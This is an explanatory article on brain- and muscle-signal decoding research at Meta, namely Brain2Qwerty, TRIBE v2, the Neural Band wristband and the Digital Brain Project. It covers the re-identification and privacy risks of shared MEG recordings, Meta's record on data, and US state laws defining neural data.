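Researchers who build these decoders are among those calling for rules. The Texas researchers wanted policies to protect mental privacy even while technical limits prevented wide use of their system, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*. Tang and Huth later called for new rights and regulations. Horikawa wants regulation and explicit informed consent, partly because a decoder might reveal thoughts before a person decides to put them into words.

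Someone can consistently say that private thoughts are safe from today's decoders and that rules should come first. Lalor's judgement still fits the evidence, especially for v2, which needs a shielded room and a willing typist. But in 2023, moving a decoder between people seemed firmly out of reach, and Tang and Huth showed it was possible only about a year later. Relying on the remaining limits to last would be unwise.

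Brain recordings can also be stored and analysed again with newer methods. A later decoder might extract more from a recording than current ones can, and by then the person could no longer disrupt the decoding by refusing to cooperate or by deliberately thinking about something else, such as animals.

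## What is Meta's neuroscience research, and is it meant for products?

Meta has worked on reading signals from the nervous system in two separate projects. One began in 2017 as a plan for typing by thought. Four years later it switched from brain signals to muscle signals, and it led to a wristband that Meta now sells. The other is the work of the neuroscience team in Meta's AI laboratory that produced Brain2Qwerty. Jean-Rémi King, who leads the team, says it is not working towards a product, and most of the evidence supports this. But Meta may still benefit from the research, and King's statement doesn't bind the company.

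### From typing by thought to a wristband

In April 2017 Facebook, now Meta, announced plans for a system that would let users type "straight from your brain". Regina Dugan, who ran its hardware laboratory Building 8, set a target of 100 words a minute, about five times as fast as typing on a phone. She ruled out implants, and the company planned to shine near-infrared light through the skull and infer brain activity from the light that came back. Dugan said the device would pick up only words a person had already decided to share.

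Nobody knew whether a computer could decode speech from the brain quickly enough, so Facebook also paid for research with implants, which give a much clearer signal. Edward Chang's group at the University of California, San Francisco worked with three epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients listened to questions and gave answers aloud from a fixed list. In results from 2019, the decoder identified up to 76% of the questions and 61% of the answers, compared with 20% and 7% for guessing.

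Facebook's other university partners included Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Washington University in St. Louis (Fortune, 2019). The same article cited researchers who doubted that "Silicon Valley enthusiasm and zeal alone" would quickly produce a way to record nerve cells firing without surgery.

They were right to doubt it. In July 2021 Facebook stopped developing the consumer headset and turned to wrist-worn devices, which it expected to bring to market sooner. That month Chang's group reported the first speech implant for a paralysed man, the one with a 50-word vocabulary. Facebook's programme had helped pay for this medical advance.

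By then Facebook already owned CTRL-labs, a New York start-up developing the alternative, a wristband to control computers. It had bought the company in September 2019 for a reported $500 million to $1 billion.

The wristband uses electromyography (EMG), the recording of electrical activity in muscles. When a person moves a finger, the motor cortex sends a command down the spinal cord to motor neurons, whose nerve fibres run to muscles in the forearm and hand. Each time a motor neuron fires, the muscle fibres it controls produce a small electrical pulse. Electrodes inside the band pick up these pulses through the skin, and a neural network identifies the movement, such as a pinch or a thumb swipe.

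This signal is much easier to decode than the brain's magnetic field because the muscles lie close to the electrodes and their pulses are strong enough to record in an ordinary room. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Meta's wristband researchers trained their models on data from thousands of people, and the models worked for new users without further training. People wrote about 21 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen. Meta has sold the band since September 2025 with its Ray-Ban Display glasses, which have a small screen in one lens.

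Meta calls the product the Neural Band. The name is defensible because the commands come from nerve cells, but it could easily mislead buyers. The band detects only signals that reach the muscles. It can pick up a contraction too slight to see, so the user hardly has to move, but if a thought sends no command to the hand, the band has nothing to record. This doesn't settle whether the law should count such signals as neural data.

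| | EMG wristband | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | muscles | brain, mainly the motor cortex |
| Equipment | a band on the wrist | an MEG scanner in a shielded room |
| New users | works without training on their data | not shown to work |
| Text entry | about 21 words a minute, live | no live output |

Both systems depend largely on commands to the fingers, which Brain2Qwerty detects in the brain and the wristband detects at the wrist. For a healthy customer who wants to type without a keyboard, the wristband is better in almost every way. Brain2Qwerty's approach would have an advantage only for people whose commands can't reach the muscles, such as some people with paralysis. Meta therefore has little reason to develop it for the people who buy its glasses.

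### What King's team has decoded

King's Brain & AI team belongs to FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the laboratory that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded at Facebook in 2013. In *Meta Neuroscientist King*, a March 2025 interview in The Decoder, King guesses that FAIR hired a neuroscientist so that its researchers would not all think the same way, but nobody at the company ever explained the decision. He was free to continue the research he was already doing.

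The team's first widely reported decoder, from 2022, decoded speech that people were hearing. The version published in 2023 used three seconds of MEG recordings to pick the matching stretch of speech from more than 1,000 candidates. It was right 41% of the time on average and up to 80% for the best volunteers. Because it could only choose from a list of candidates, it could not write out what a person was hearing.

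Later in 2023, the team decoded images that people in an MEG scanner were looking at. Its method was about seven times as good as older linear decoders at finding the right photograph in a collection. The new pictures it generated from the brain signal often showed the right kind of object but got details such as its position wrong.

The 2025 study of individual words was much larger, with recordings from 723 people who read or heard about five million words in English, French or Dutch. The decoder did better with MEG than with EEG, and with reading than with listening. Jayalath and Parker Jones found a timing shortcut in this method, so at least some of its apparent success with heard words did not come from brain activity.

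The team's three earlier studies decoded what people perceived, whereas Brain2Qwerty, which it first presented in 2025, decodes something they do. A patient who wants to communicate needs a system that decodes what they do. King made this point about the heard-speech study, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *By Reading Brainwaves, an A.I. Aims to Predict What Words People Listened*, and added that nobody had "any clue" whether decoding thought was possible.

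### TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that works in the opposite direction. It takes a video, a sound recording or a text and predicts what an fMRI scanner would record in someone who watched, heard or read it.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*, three existing Meta models first turn the pictures, sound and words into lists of numbers. A transformer combines the lists, and a final layer, which can differ from person to person, converts the result into predicted activity at about 70,000 points in the brain. The earlier version predicted activity at only 1,000 points, which explains the "70x resolution increase" in Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026).

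The Decoder also writes that Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. But *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the model, reports that the main training data was about 450 hours of scans from only 25 people. The other 695 served mainly to test whether the model worked on people it hadn't been trained on. This makes the result more impressive, because a model trained on 25 brains that can predict the responses of hundreds of others has captured something brains have in common.

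To measure accuracy, d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the average response of a group. On their cleanest dataset, the correlation was nearly 0.4, about twice the correlation between a typical volunteer's scan and the group average. One person's scan contains noise from heartbeats and head movements, which the model's prediction doesn't have. Still, a correlation of 0.4 means the prediction accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the group's response.

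The researchers also repeated classic experiments on the model instead of on people. When they showed it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it predicted activity in the regions known to specialise in each. It also predicted that the left half of the brain would respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, as it does in real scans. Scanner time is expensive, so neuroscientists could use such a model to try out an experiment before booking volunteers.

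It is less clear how far they should trust TRIBE v2. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests left out some of the best-established facts about the senses, such as how early visual areas map the position of objects in view. TRIBE v2 may handle position badly because it averages visual features across the picture. More broadly, researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity helps to explain it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November. It lists Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among those building such models.

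### Why prediction raises commercial questions

Neuroscientists call a model like TRIBE v2 an encoding model because it estimates the brain activity that a stimulus, such as a video, causes. A decoder uses a recording of brain activity to estimate what the person was perceiving or doing.

The difference matters for privacy because a decoder reveals something about the person in the scanner. TRIBE v2 needs no new recording and normally predicts an average response, so it can't reveal what any particular viewer is thinking. It can be adapted to one person, but only with scans of that person. However, the Texas fMRI decoder used an encoding model to check its guesses, so better encoding models could also lead to better decoders.

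However, an encoding model is the more obvious tool for advertising. A company could run an advertisement through TRIBE v2 and revise it until the predicted response looked right, without scanning anyone. The Keyword, a marketing publication, notes that Meta has not presented the model as an advertising tool but that marketers are interested in using it as one. Outsiders have already built *Ad Brain Scorer*, which uses TRIBE v2 to rate uploaded advertisements on seven "cognitive dimensions".

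The idea has some scientific basis. Earlier studies found that brain activity measured in a small group could help predict which songs would sell or which crowdfunding projects would succeed. Predicted activity might do the same without the cost of a scanner.

So far there is little sign that it does. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran 48 YouTube videos through a version of TRIBE whose description matches v2. For each second *t* of a video, they combined the predicted activity *P* at all *V* points on the brain's surface into one number:

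$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} P_{t,v}^2}$$

A high value means the model predicts a strong response from the brain as a whole. Sahu and Pandey compared this curve with YouTube's data on the moments viewers replay most. Viewers often replay the opening of a video whatever it contains, so the researchers first removed the effect of position. The remaining correlation was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero and about the same as the correlation for the soundtrack's loudness.

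They then trained a second model to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity, and the correlation rose to 0.47. But the average replay curve of the other videos gave the same correlation without any brain predictions. Anyone selling a "brain score" for advertisements could skip this comparison and sincerely believe that the score worked.

The study was limited to the first minute of videos that were already popular. The model's output also left out a region deep in the brain that matters for reward and that featured in the earlier research on songs and crowdfunding. A larger study, or one that measured sales instead of replays, might find a small effect.

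Even then, Meta would have less use for predicted brain responses than most companies, because it can already see which advertisements its users watch, skip and click on. The predictions would be worth having only if they added to that, as they might for an advertisement that nobody has seen yet. The licence for TRIBE v2 forbids recipients from using the model commercially, but it doesn't restrict Meta.

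### Open tools and the Digital Brain Project

Meta describes Brain2Qwerty v2 and TRIBE v2 as parts of one effort to build open models of the brain. The effort also includes two software tools for other researchers. InfoQ describes NeuralSet as a Python package for processing signals such as MEG and EEG, and NeuralBench as a common framework for testing AI models of brain activity. Shared tests would help researchers avoid unfair comparisons such as the one with Meta's 8% baseline.

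The biggest obstacle is a shortage of data. Both Brain2Qwerty v2 and TRIBE v2 were still improving when their developers ran out of recordings. Meta funds the Digital Brain Project, which pays other laboratories to collect more. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation in Paris coordinates the project, and the Université de Montréal is a partner. The fund was $5 million when Meta presented Brain2Qwerty v2. A month later it tripled to $15 million, according to *The Digital Brain Project* (Rothschild Hospital Foundation, 2026).

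Nine teams, chosen from 58 applicants, will receive up to $500,000 each. They plan to record people playing games, solving problems and making decisions in MEG or high-field MRI scanners. These recordings would help with a weakness that d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge in TRIBE v2, which treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model how it produces behaviour. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) explains that one of the funded groups will use its share to study vision with a very powerful MRI scanner.

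Meta has a seat on the project's executive committee, but an independent scientific committee selects the teams. One of its members works for Mistral AI, a French competitor of Meta. The organisers promise to publish all the anonymised recordings and the models built from them, so Meta's rivals will be able to use them too. This openness would make the project poorly suited to developing a secret product, but Meta would still get data that no single laboratory could collect, which is especially useful to a company with enough computing power to use it well.

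In the announcement, Rothschild Hospital Foundation calls the ability to model brain signals in this way an "essential prerequisite" for brain–computer interfaces, which it expects to play a growing part in neurosurgery. These interfaces would be medical devices, and the announcement does not mention Meta making them.

### How much weight does King's statement deserve?

King told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the team's work was not aimed at products, and that he saw no path to one because the problem was too difficult. He had already told *Time* in 2022 that the research on heard speech had no commercial purpose and that Meta's management was not directing it, as Smithsonian Magazine reports.

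The research fits that account. A company building a consumer device would be unlikely to choose a room-sized scanner or publish its code for competitors to use. The Next Web judged Brain2Qwerty v2 "nowhere near a product", largely because of the scanner. Meta also spent far more on the device it did want to sell. Even at the lowest reported price, CTRL-labs cost more than thirty times as much as the whole Digital Brain Project.

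But King's reason for seeing no path to a product is practical, and practical obstacles can shrink. The Decoder reports that the Brain2Qwerty researchers see portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature as a route to clinical use. If such sensors became cheap and no longer needed a shielded room, King's objection that a product is "too difficult" would no longer apply. King also speaks for a research team, and other people would decide whether to build a product. Facebook's reversal in 2021 shows how quickly a company's plans in this area can change, though in that case the company moved away from reading brain signals.

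Meta's stated aims are mostly medical and scientific. It hopes to help patients communicate and to speed up the diagnosis and treatment of neurological disorders. The medical aim appears sincere, but it is still a long way off, since Brain2Qwerty has only worked with healthy typists.

Meta is also open about how it hopes to benefit, writing in its announcement of TRIBE v2 that neuroscience could improve AI systems "by directly guiding their development". King gives the example of children, who learn a language from a few million words. That is a tiny fraction of what a large language model needs, so the brain must be doing something more efficient. An AI company that discovered how the brain does this could save a great deal of money.

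King rates the chances of this lower than the company does. In the 2025 interview with The Decoder, he said a neuroscience laboratory was unlikely to produce the next breakthrough in AI design, and that the team had stopped trying to invent new architectures itself. So far, neuroscience has benefited more from AI than the reverse. TRIBE v2 runs on models that Meta built for other purposes, and Brain2Qwerty v2 uses a language model from Alibaba. Meta's more certain gains are probably a good reputation among scientists and a team with the right expertise if brain recording ever becomes practical for consumers.

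### Where the team stands now

Joelle Pineau and Yann LeCun, whom King credits with bringing neuroscience to FAIR, have both left. Pineau, who led the laboratory, announced her departure in April 2025 (Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach, is stepping*, 2025). That summer Meta put its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, whose task is to build superintelligent AI. FAIR remained the main research hub, but its job was to develop ideas that Meta could later use to train larger models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang as Meta reshuffles its top AI*. LeCun then resigned to found a company, leaving at the end of the year (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*).

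Meta went through more upheaval in spring 2026, when it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) describes an unhappy workforce. The neuroscience team would seem vulnerable to such cuts because it is small and its leader says it has no product to offer.

Yet the work continued. In May, the TRIBE v2 paper listed King and all seven co-authors as members of FAIR, and Brain2Qwerty v2 came out of the same laboratory in June. The extra $10 million for the Digital Brain Project followed at the end of July, after the cuts. It is unclear how large the team is now, or whether its researchers are as free to choose their own questions as King was in 2025.

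## What brain data does Meta hold, and what could go wrong?

The brain recordings behind Brain2Qwerty come from at most 44 people, 35 for v1 and nine for v2. All volunteered for research, and nothing suggests that Meta has recorded the brains of its users. Most of the present risk therefore falls on the volunteers. A brain recording is distinctive enough to be matched with another recording of the same person. The larger worry is that Meta might one day collect such data from customers, and its handling of other sensitive data gives people reason to distrust it.

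### What the recordings contain, and who has them

The v1 volunteers were right-handed native Spanish speakers with no declared history of neurological or psychiatric illness. To qualify, they had to listen to words and type them with at least 80% accuracy while a cardboard box hid the keyboard. Lévy and colleagues report that the volunteers gave informed consent and earned 12 euros an hour, and that the local ethics committee approved the study. The Basque and Spanish governments supported the research, and the European Union supported parts of it.

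The public v1 files contain much more data than the decoder used. BCBL released the raw MEG recordings, which have a thousand measurements a second from each sensor. Before training v1, Lévy and colleagues reduced them to 50 measurements a second and filtered out all rhythms faster than 20 cycles a second. The public files also include the time of every keypress.

BCBL removed the eye-tracking data as well as the structural MRI scans and videos. Some information about eye movements probably remains, because three of the 64 EEG channels were meant to record them. BCBL describes the removed material as part of an "internal dataset", so somebody presumably still has it, but neither BCBL's page nor the preprint identifies who. Meta's researchers must have had access to the brain recordings and key logs to train the model. It is unclear whether they also had the scans and videos.

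Less is public about v2. Neither Meta's post nor the abstract by Zhang and colleagues mentions an ethics committee, the terms of consent or who keeps the recordings. The data will reportedly stay private until a journal publishes the paper.

| Data | People | Where recorded | Who can download it | Unclear from the public descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Qwerty v1 | 35 volunteers | BCBL, San Sebastián | anyone, for non-commercial use | who holds the MRI scans and videos |
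| Brain2Qwerty v2 | 9 volunteers | BCBL, according to Wright | nobody outside the project so far | ethics approval, consent terms, who holds the data |
| Digital Brain Project, which Meta funds | volunteers of nine research teams | the teams' laboratories | anyone, once the teams publish | how many people, and what will be removed |

Meta has recorded muscle signals from far more people than brain signals, because it needed training data for its wristband. In 2024 it published 346 hours of muscle recordings from the wrists of 108 people typing on a keyboard.

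### Can someone identify a volunteer?

A brain recording with the name removed still contains the person's characteristic patterns of activity. If the same person appears in a second dataset, someone could match the two recordings and combine what each reveals. *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation* (da Silva Castanheira, Orozco Perez and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such matching works with MEG.

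They used recordings of people resting in the scanner. For each recording, they calculated either the strength of different brain rhythms in 68 regions of the cortex or how closely activity in each pair of regions was related. They then compared every person's first recording with everyone's second recording and chose the most similar one:

$$\hat{\jmath}(i)=\arg\max_j\ r(a_i,b_j)$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern from person *i*'s first recording, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the pattern from person *j*'s second, and *r* is the correlation between them. The match is correct if the chosen person is *i*.

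| Recordings compared | People | Correct, using links between regions | Correct, using strength of rhythms | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one session | 158 | 94.9% | 96.2% | 0.6% |
| Sessions on different days | 47 | 89.4% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 30-second extracts from different days | 47 | 83.8% | 61.6% | 2.1% |

The sessions on different days were almost seven months apart on average, so the patterns are fairly stable. When the researchers ran the same analysis on recordings of the empty scanner from the same days, accuracy fell below 20%. This makes it unlikely that the method was mainly recognising equipment noise or the position of each person's head.

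The v1 volunteers were typing rather than resting, which could make it harder to match their recordings with those from another study. But Wu, Ramdas and Wehbe (2022), in *Brainprints*, found that some patterns persist when the task changes. They matched 77 people's resting recordings with recordings of the same people doing a memory task, and were right 77% of the time, though both recordings came from the same day. They also matched MEG with EEG recordings for 15 people who had looked at the same pictures in both machines on different days, and were right 43% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

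Wu and colleagues describe how this could harm someone. A member of a university laboratory takes part in a colleague's experiment, and the laboratory publishes the recordings without names. The person later moves to another city and joins a hospital study of early Alzheimer's disease, which also publishes its recordings. A match between the two datasets shows that somebody from the laboratory has Alzheimer's. If only one member moved to that city, anyone who knows this can identify the person.

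In this example, the match reveals the name only because someone also knows who moved. Without that knowledge or a named recording, matching two anonymous recordings shows only that they belong to the same unknown person. Mainly for this reason, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, consider the danger small for most kinds of brain data. Their group of 26 specialists included da Silva Castanheira, the first author of the matching study.

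The group rated two risks from 1 (low) to 5 (high): re-identification, which means discovering who a person is, and singling out, which means telling one person's data apart from everyone else's. Raw MEG and EEG recordings scored 2 for re-identification and 3 for singling out. Raw structural MRI scans scored 4 and 5, because software can reconstruct a face from the scan and compare it with photographs. In one study that Pernet and colleagues cite, commercial face-recognition systems matched at least 92% of 182 people this way. BCBL therefore removed the most identifying material by leaving out the MRI scans.

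The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Only four people took part in the discussion that covered MEG and EEG, and neuroimaging researchers have an interest in being able to share data. But the reasoning behind the low score is sound, because no large public collection of MEG recordings has names attached. Matching would also be harder in a larger population. For MRI scans with the faces removed, Pernet and colleagues report that identification accuracy fell from 9.6% with 157 possible people to 0.03% with 865,000.

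That is less reassuring for anyone already suspected of taking part. The v1 volunteers are a small group recruited through one research centre, so a hospital or laboratory with a named recording of one of them would need to compare it with only a few dozen others. The organisations best placed to identify a volunteer are those that already have recordings of named people, possibly including BCBL and Meta.

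The key logs may offer another way to identify volunteers, which a privacy review of the brain signals alone would miss. Pernet and colleagues list typing rhythm among the behavioural traits that digital companies use to single people out for advertising. The public v1 files contain the timing of thousands of keypresses from each volunteer. Someone with typing records from named people could try to match them to these files without analysing any brain activity. The unusual keyboard and the lack of visible text would make this harder, and nobody appears to have tried it on these files.

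Details about participants can also identify them. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) examined the participant information in six public datasets of brain recordings. It found nothing that directly identified anyone or obviously linked them to other data, but unusual combinations of details could still put some people at risk. Pernet and colleagues add that facts such as age are generally more identifying than scores on clinical questionnaires. BCBL's public page gives only averages for age and sex, which is safer than listing them for each person.

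### Could the recordings reveal illness or other traits?

A brain recording made for a typing experiment might contain signs of an illness that neither the volunteer nor the researchers know about. Neurologists already use MEG to look for epileptic activity, and later methods may detect other conditions. A volunteer who agrees to the experiment probably expects researchers to study only typing.

The evidence for this so far is modest. In an exploratory analysis, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues looked for links between brain rhythms and facts about their participants, some of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or chronic pain. One pattern of rhythms was associated with being younger (a correlation of 0.3), being female (0.4) and belonging to a patient group (0.5). These group differences do not show that anyone could diagnose a particular person from a recording.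 The links were also weaker when the researchers used connections between brain regions instead.

The v1 recordings are probably less useful for this purpose than clinical ones, because the volunteers were typing and had declared no relevant illness. They could still fall ill later. Wu and colleagues imagine an insurer using an old scan to argue that a customer's disease began before the customer knew about it. The insurer would need to identify the person and have a reliable test for early disease. Neither would be easy, but decades could pass between the recording and its use, and both could become easier in that time.

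One health-related detail is already public. BCBL states on its page that the participant labelled S23 had a metallic implant, so researchers should leave that recording out of the analysis. The page doesn't name the participant, but anyone who identified S23 would learn a medical fact without decoding any brain data.

The raw signal BCBL released includes fast brain rhythms that Brain2Qwerty never used. This helps scientists study new questions, but it also means no one can list in advance everything the data might reveal. That would be even more true of the much longer v2 recordings. The extra hours would do little to help someone match recordings to people, since Wu and colleagues found that about 50 seconds was generally enough when the task stayed the same. They would be more useful for finding weak signs of a disease or trait.

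### Public release is permanent

BCBL could take the v1 files offline, but it could not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Public files can spread quickly. The dataset's page recorded 1,516 downloads in a single month, although many were probably partial or automated, and some people may have downloaded the files more than once. The Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use, but that would not stop someone who was willing to break it. BCBL also cannot revoke the licence for those who already have the data and follow the terms.

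Consent addresses part of this concern. The volunteers were healthy adults who chose to take part, and BCBL says its approved ethics protocol covers the recordings. However, neither BCBL's page nor the preprint includes the consent form, so outsiders can't tell how clearly it explained public release. Even a good form could not describe methods that do not exist yet. Consent to sharing is most meaningful if volunteers understand that they can leave the study but may not be able to withdraw their data.

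Sharing brain data also has substantial benefits. Pernet and colleagues cite an analysis that found 913 publications based on brain data shared through one initiative. Recording the same data again would have cost roughly $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion. Sharing also lets independent researchers check a company's claims, which is especially valuable when the company has a reputation to promote. If Meta kept all its brain data secret, the public would have to take more of its claims on trust.

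Technical protection can reduce the risk, but not reliably. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) proposes a way to hide people's identities in public EEG recordings. The method works on a summary of how the signals from different electrodes vary together. According to the paper's ethics statement, an attacker who analyses the released signal in another form can still identify people to a substantial degree, and overconfidence in a defence would be worse than having no defence.

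Controlled access would be a better compromise for v2. Researchers could apply to use the recordings and promise not to identify anyone, or send their software to run where the data is stored. Pernet and colleagues discuss both options, though they note that even a model's results can leak information. Researchers could still check v2, though less conveniently, and that seems worth it when there are only nine people and so much data from each.

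### Why people distrust Meta in particular

Named experts have mostly warned about companies in general. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* (2025), the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste called for urgent legal protection of neural data in consumer technology. He was responding to research with implants, not to Brain2Qwerty. But one columnist singled out Meta after it presented v1, asking what it would mean for the company to become the gatekeeper of brain-to-text devices. Anonymous online comments don't reliably show how many people share these concerns, because one person can post several and unconcerned people have little reason to post.

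The distrust has a basis in Meta's record. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle accusations by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their control over their personal information. According to the FTC, Facebook had asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts and then also used them for advertising. The settlement, which a court approved in April 2020, requires a privacy programme and outside assessments for 20 years. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully and proposed stricter terms, which Meta contested.

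The second case involved health information from the period-tracking app Flo. Women entered details about menstruation and pregnancy, and Facebook software inside the app sent the company information about this activity. In August 2025 a jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated California's privacy law by collecting this information without consent, with damages to be decided later. Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it was considering its legal options. It also said that its terms forbid app developers from sending it health information.

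Facial recognition is perhaps the closest comparison with brain data. People uploaded photographs to share with friends, and Facebook analysed them to recognise faces. The company shut down the feature in 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion people's face templates. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had analysed faces without proper consent, though it did not admit wrongdoing. The case shows that data people share for one reason can become more revealing when a company applies a new method to it.

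None of these cases involved research volunteers or a study with an ethics committee. They are still relevant to whether people should rely on Meta's stated intentions, because each dispute was about a use that people did not expect. There is no public evidence that Meta has misused any brain recording.

### Would Meta use the recordings for advertising?

An advertising company would value a signal that showed what its users wanted, and critics fear that brain data could provide one.

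The existing recordings are almost useless for that. They come from a few dozen people typing sentences that researchers chose, so they contain no reactions to products and no record of what the volunteers like. Nothing public connects them to anyone's Facebook or Instagram account. Even if Meta made that connection, it would learn about at most 44 of its billions of users. Pernet and colleagues argue that sharing most brain data is in theory no riskier than the profiling digital companies already do using people's clicks and scrolling. That is only partly comforting, since many people object to the profiling too.

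The legal limits on Meta's own use of the data are hard to judge from outside, because neither the preprint nor the dataset page describes Meta's agreement with BCBL. BCBL's non-commercial licence applies to people who download the v1 data, but Meta may have wider rights under that agreement. Meta could easily make a public promise never to combine the volunteers' recordings with advertising data, which would be more reassuring than the small size of the dataset.

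### What if customers replaced volunteers?

The small number of volunteers limits the risk to the public, but that number could grow. The researchers see more recordings as a way to improve v2, according to The Decoder, and medical research is a good reason to record more volunteers. But if recording the brain ever became cheap, a company with a consumer device could collect far more data from its customers than any laboratory could.

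No consumer will own an MEG scanner, which is the strongest reply to this concern for now, but other companies already sell EEG headsets for home use.

Those companies show what could happen without strong protections. The Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns to protect brain data, examined the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024. Nearly all had complete control over the data users provided, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* Most could therefore use the data as they pleased, and even sell it.

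A company may not sell data even if its policy allows it to. Small firms often copy broad legal terms to avoid rewriting them later. But customers can rely only on what a company has promised, and these companies had promised little. Their security may also be poor. The ethicist Marcello Ienca and colleagues found in 2018 that most consumer brain–computer interfaces did not use secure channels to share data, and Ienca told Scientific American that this had probably not changed.

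The foundation's survey came out before Meta started selling its wristband, so it does not cover Meta's terms for that product. But Meta has already moved from volunteers to customers with the wristband.

The privacy risk depends on what data leaves the wristband. If Meta received only the commands the band recognised, such as a pinch or a swipe, it would learn little more than it does from taps on a phone. The raw muscle signals would be more sensitive, because they might show a tremor, for example, and Meta could analyse them again with better methods. When someone writes a message with the band, the decoded output is the message itself, which may be more private than anything else in the signal.

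Under the safest arrangement, Meta would keep raw signals on the device by default, ask customers separately before using the signals to train models, keep them out of advertising, and let people delete whatever they had shared. Meta's phone-number case is a good reason to make each of these commitments binding, because the company had a legitimate purpose for collecting that data too.

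## Which laws protect brain data, and would they cover Meta's?

The brain recordings behind Brain2Qwerty fall mainly under European law, because BCBL made them in Spain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no category for brain data, but its general rules on personal data probably apply. In the United States, four states have laws in force that name neural data, and two more have passed laws that take effect later. These laws would not protect the Spanish volunteers. They matter more to Americans who buy Meta's wristband, though they differ on whether its signals count as neural data.

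### How US states define neural data

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law. According to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and it can't regulate medical devices. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers brain data from medical care, but most consumer devices collect brain data outside medical care, as Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* points out.

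States have filled part of the gap, mostly by adding neural data to the "sensitive" categories in existing privacy laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* shows that their definitions vary considerably. A major difference is whether they include only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or also the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body).

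| State | In force from | Nervous system | Other limits in the definition | Consent before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | central or peripheral | only data used, or meant to be used, for identification | required |
| California | January 2025 | central or peripheral | excludes anything inferred from non-neural information | not required, but people can limit some uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | central or peripheral | excludes the physical effects of neural activity | required, with detailed rules for different uses |
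| Connecticut | July 2026 | central | none | required |
| Delaware | January 2027 | unclear | inferences can also be sensitive | required |
| Vermont | January 2028 | central | none | required |

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, ranks California's definition of neural data as the broadest, but the protection is fairly weak. A company doesn't need permission to collect neural data. Customers can tell it to limit how it uses the data, but only if it uses the data to infer characteristics about them. That right might not cover a wristband that used muscle signals only to recognise gestures.

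Colorado requires consent but covers much less. BakerHostetler's *Colorado and California Get Ahead of Neural Data Regulation* explains that the state's law places neural data within a wider category, biological data, which includes only data for identifying people. Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) reads that limit as applying to neural data too. If that is right, the law protects a brain recording when a company uses it to identify someone, but not when the company uses it to find out what they are thinking.

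Montana extended its genetic privacy law, rather than a general privacy law, to cover neural data. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls the result the most extensive state law at the time, with express consent rules for collection, marketing, research and disclosure. Connecticut has the simplest definition of neural data, which *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) quotes as "any information that is generated by measuring the activity" of a person's central nervous system.

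Vermont copied that wording into *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026), which the governor signed in June. The law firm Cooley notes in *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) that only Vermont and Connecticut leave out the peripheral nervous system. Even after a customer has agreed, Vermont requires a company's use of the data to be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it was collected for, so a company that sold a meditation headband could not normally turn its recordings into advertising insights.

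Cooley identifies two weak points in this rule. A company might plausibly argue that training its own AI models is necessary to improve the product. It might also list advertising among its purposes from the start and then argue that advertising is necessary for that purpose. If courts accepted the second argument, the limit would restrict very little.

A separate Vermont law, *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but places no duties on companies and defines none of its terms. Legislators removed the enforceable parts before passing it and asked a state advisory council to propose definitions by January 2027.

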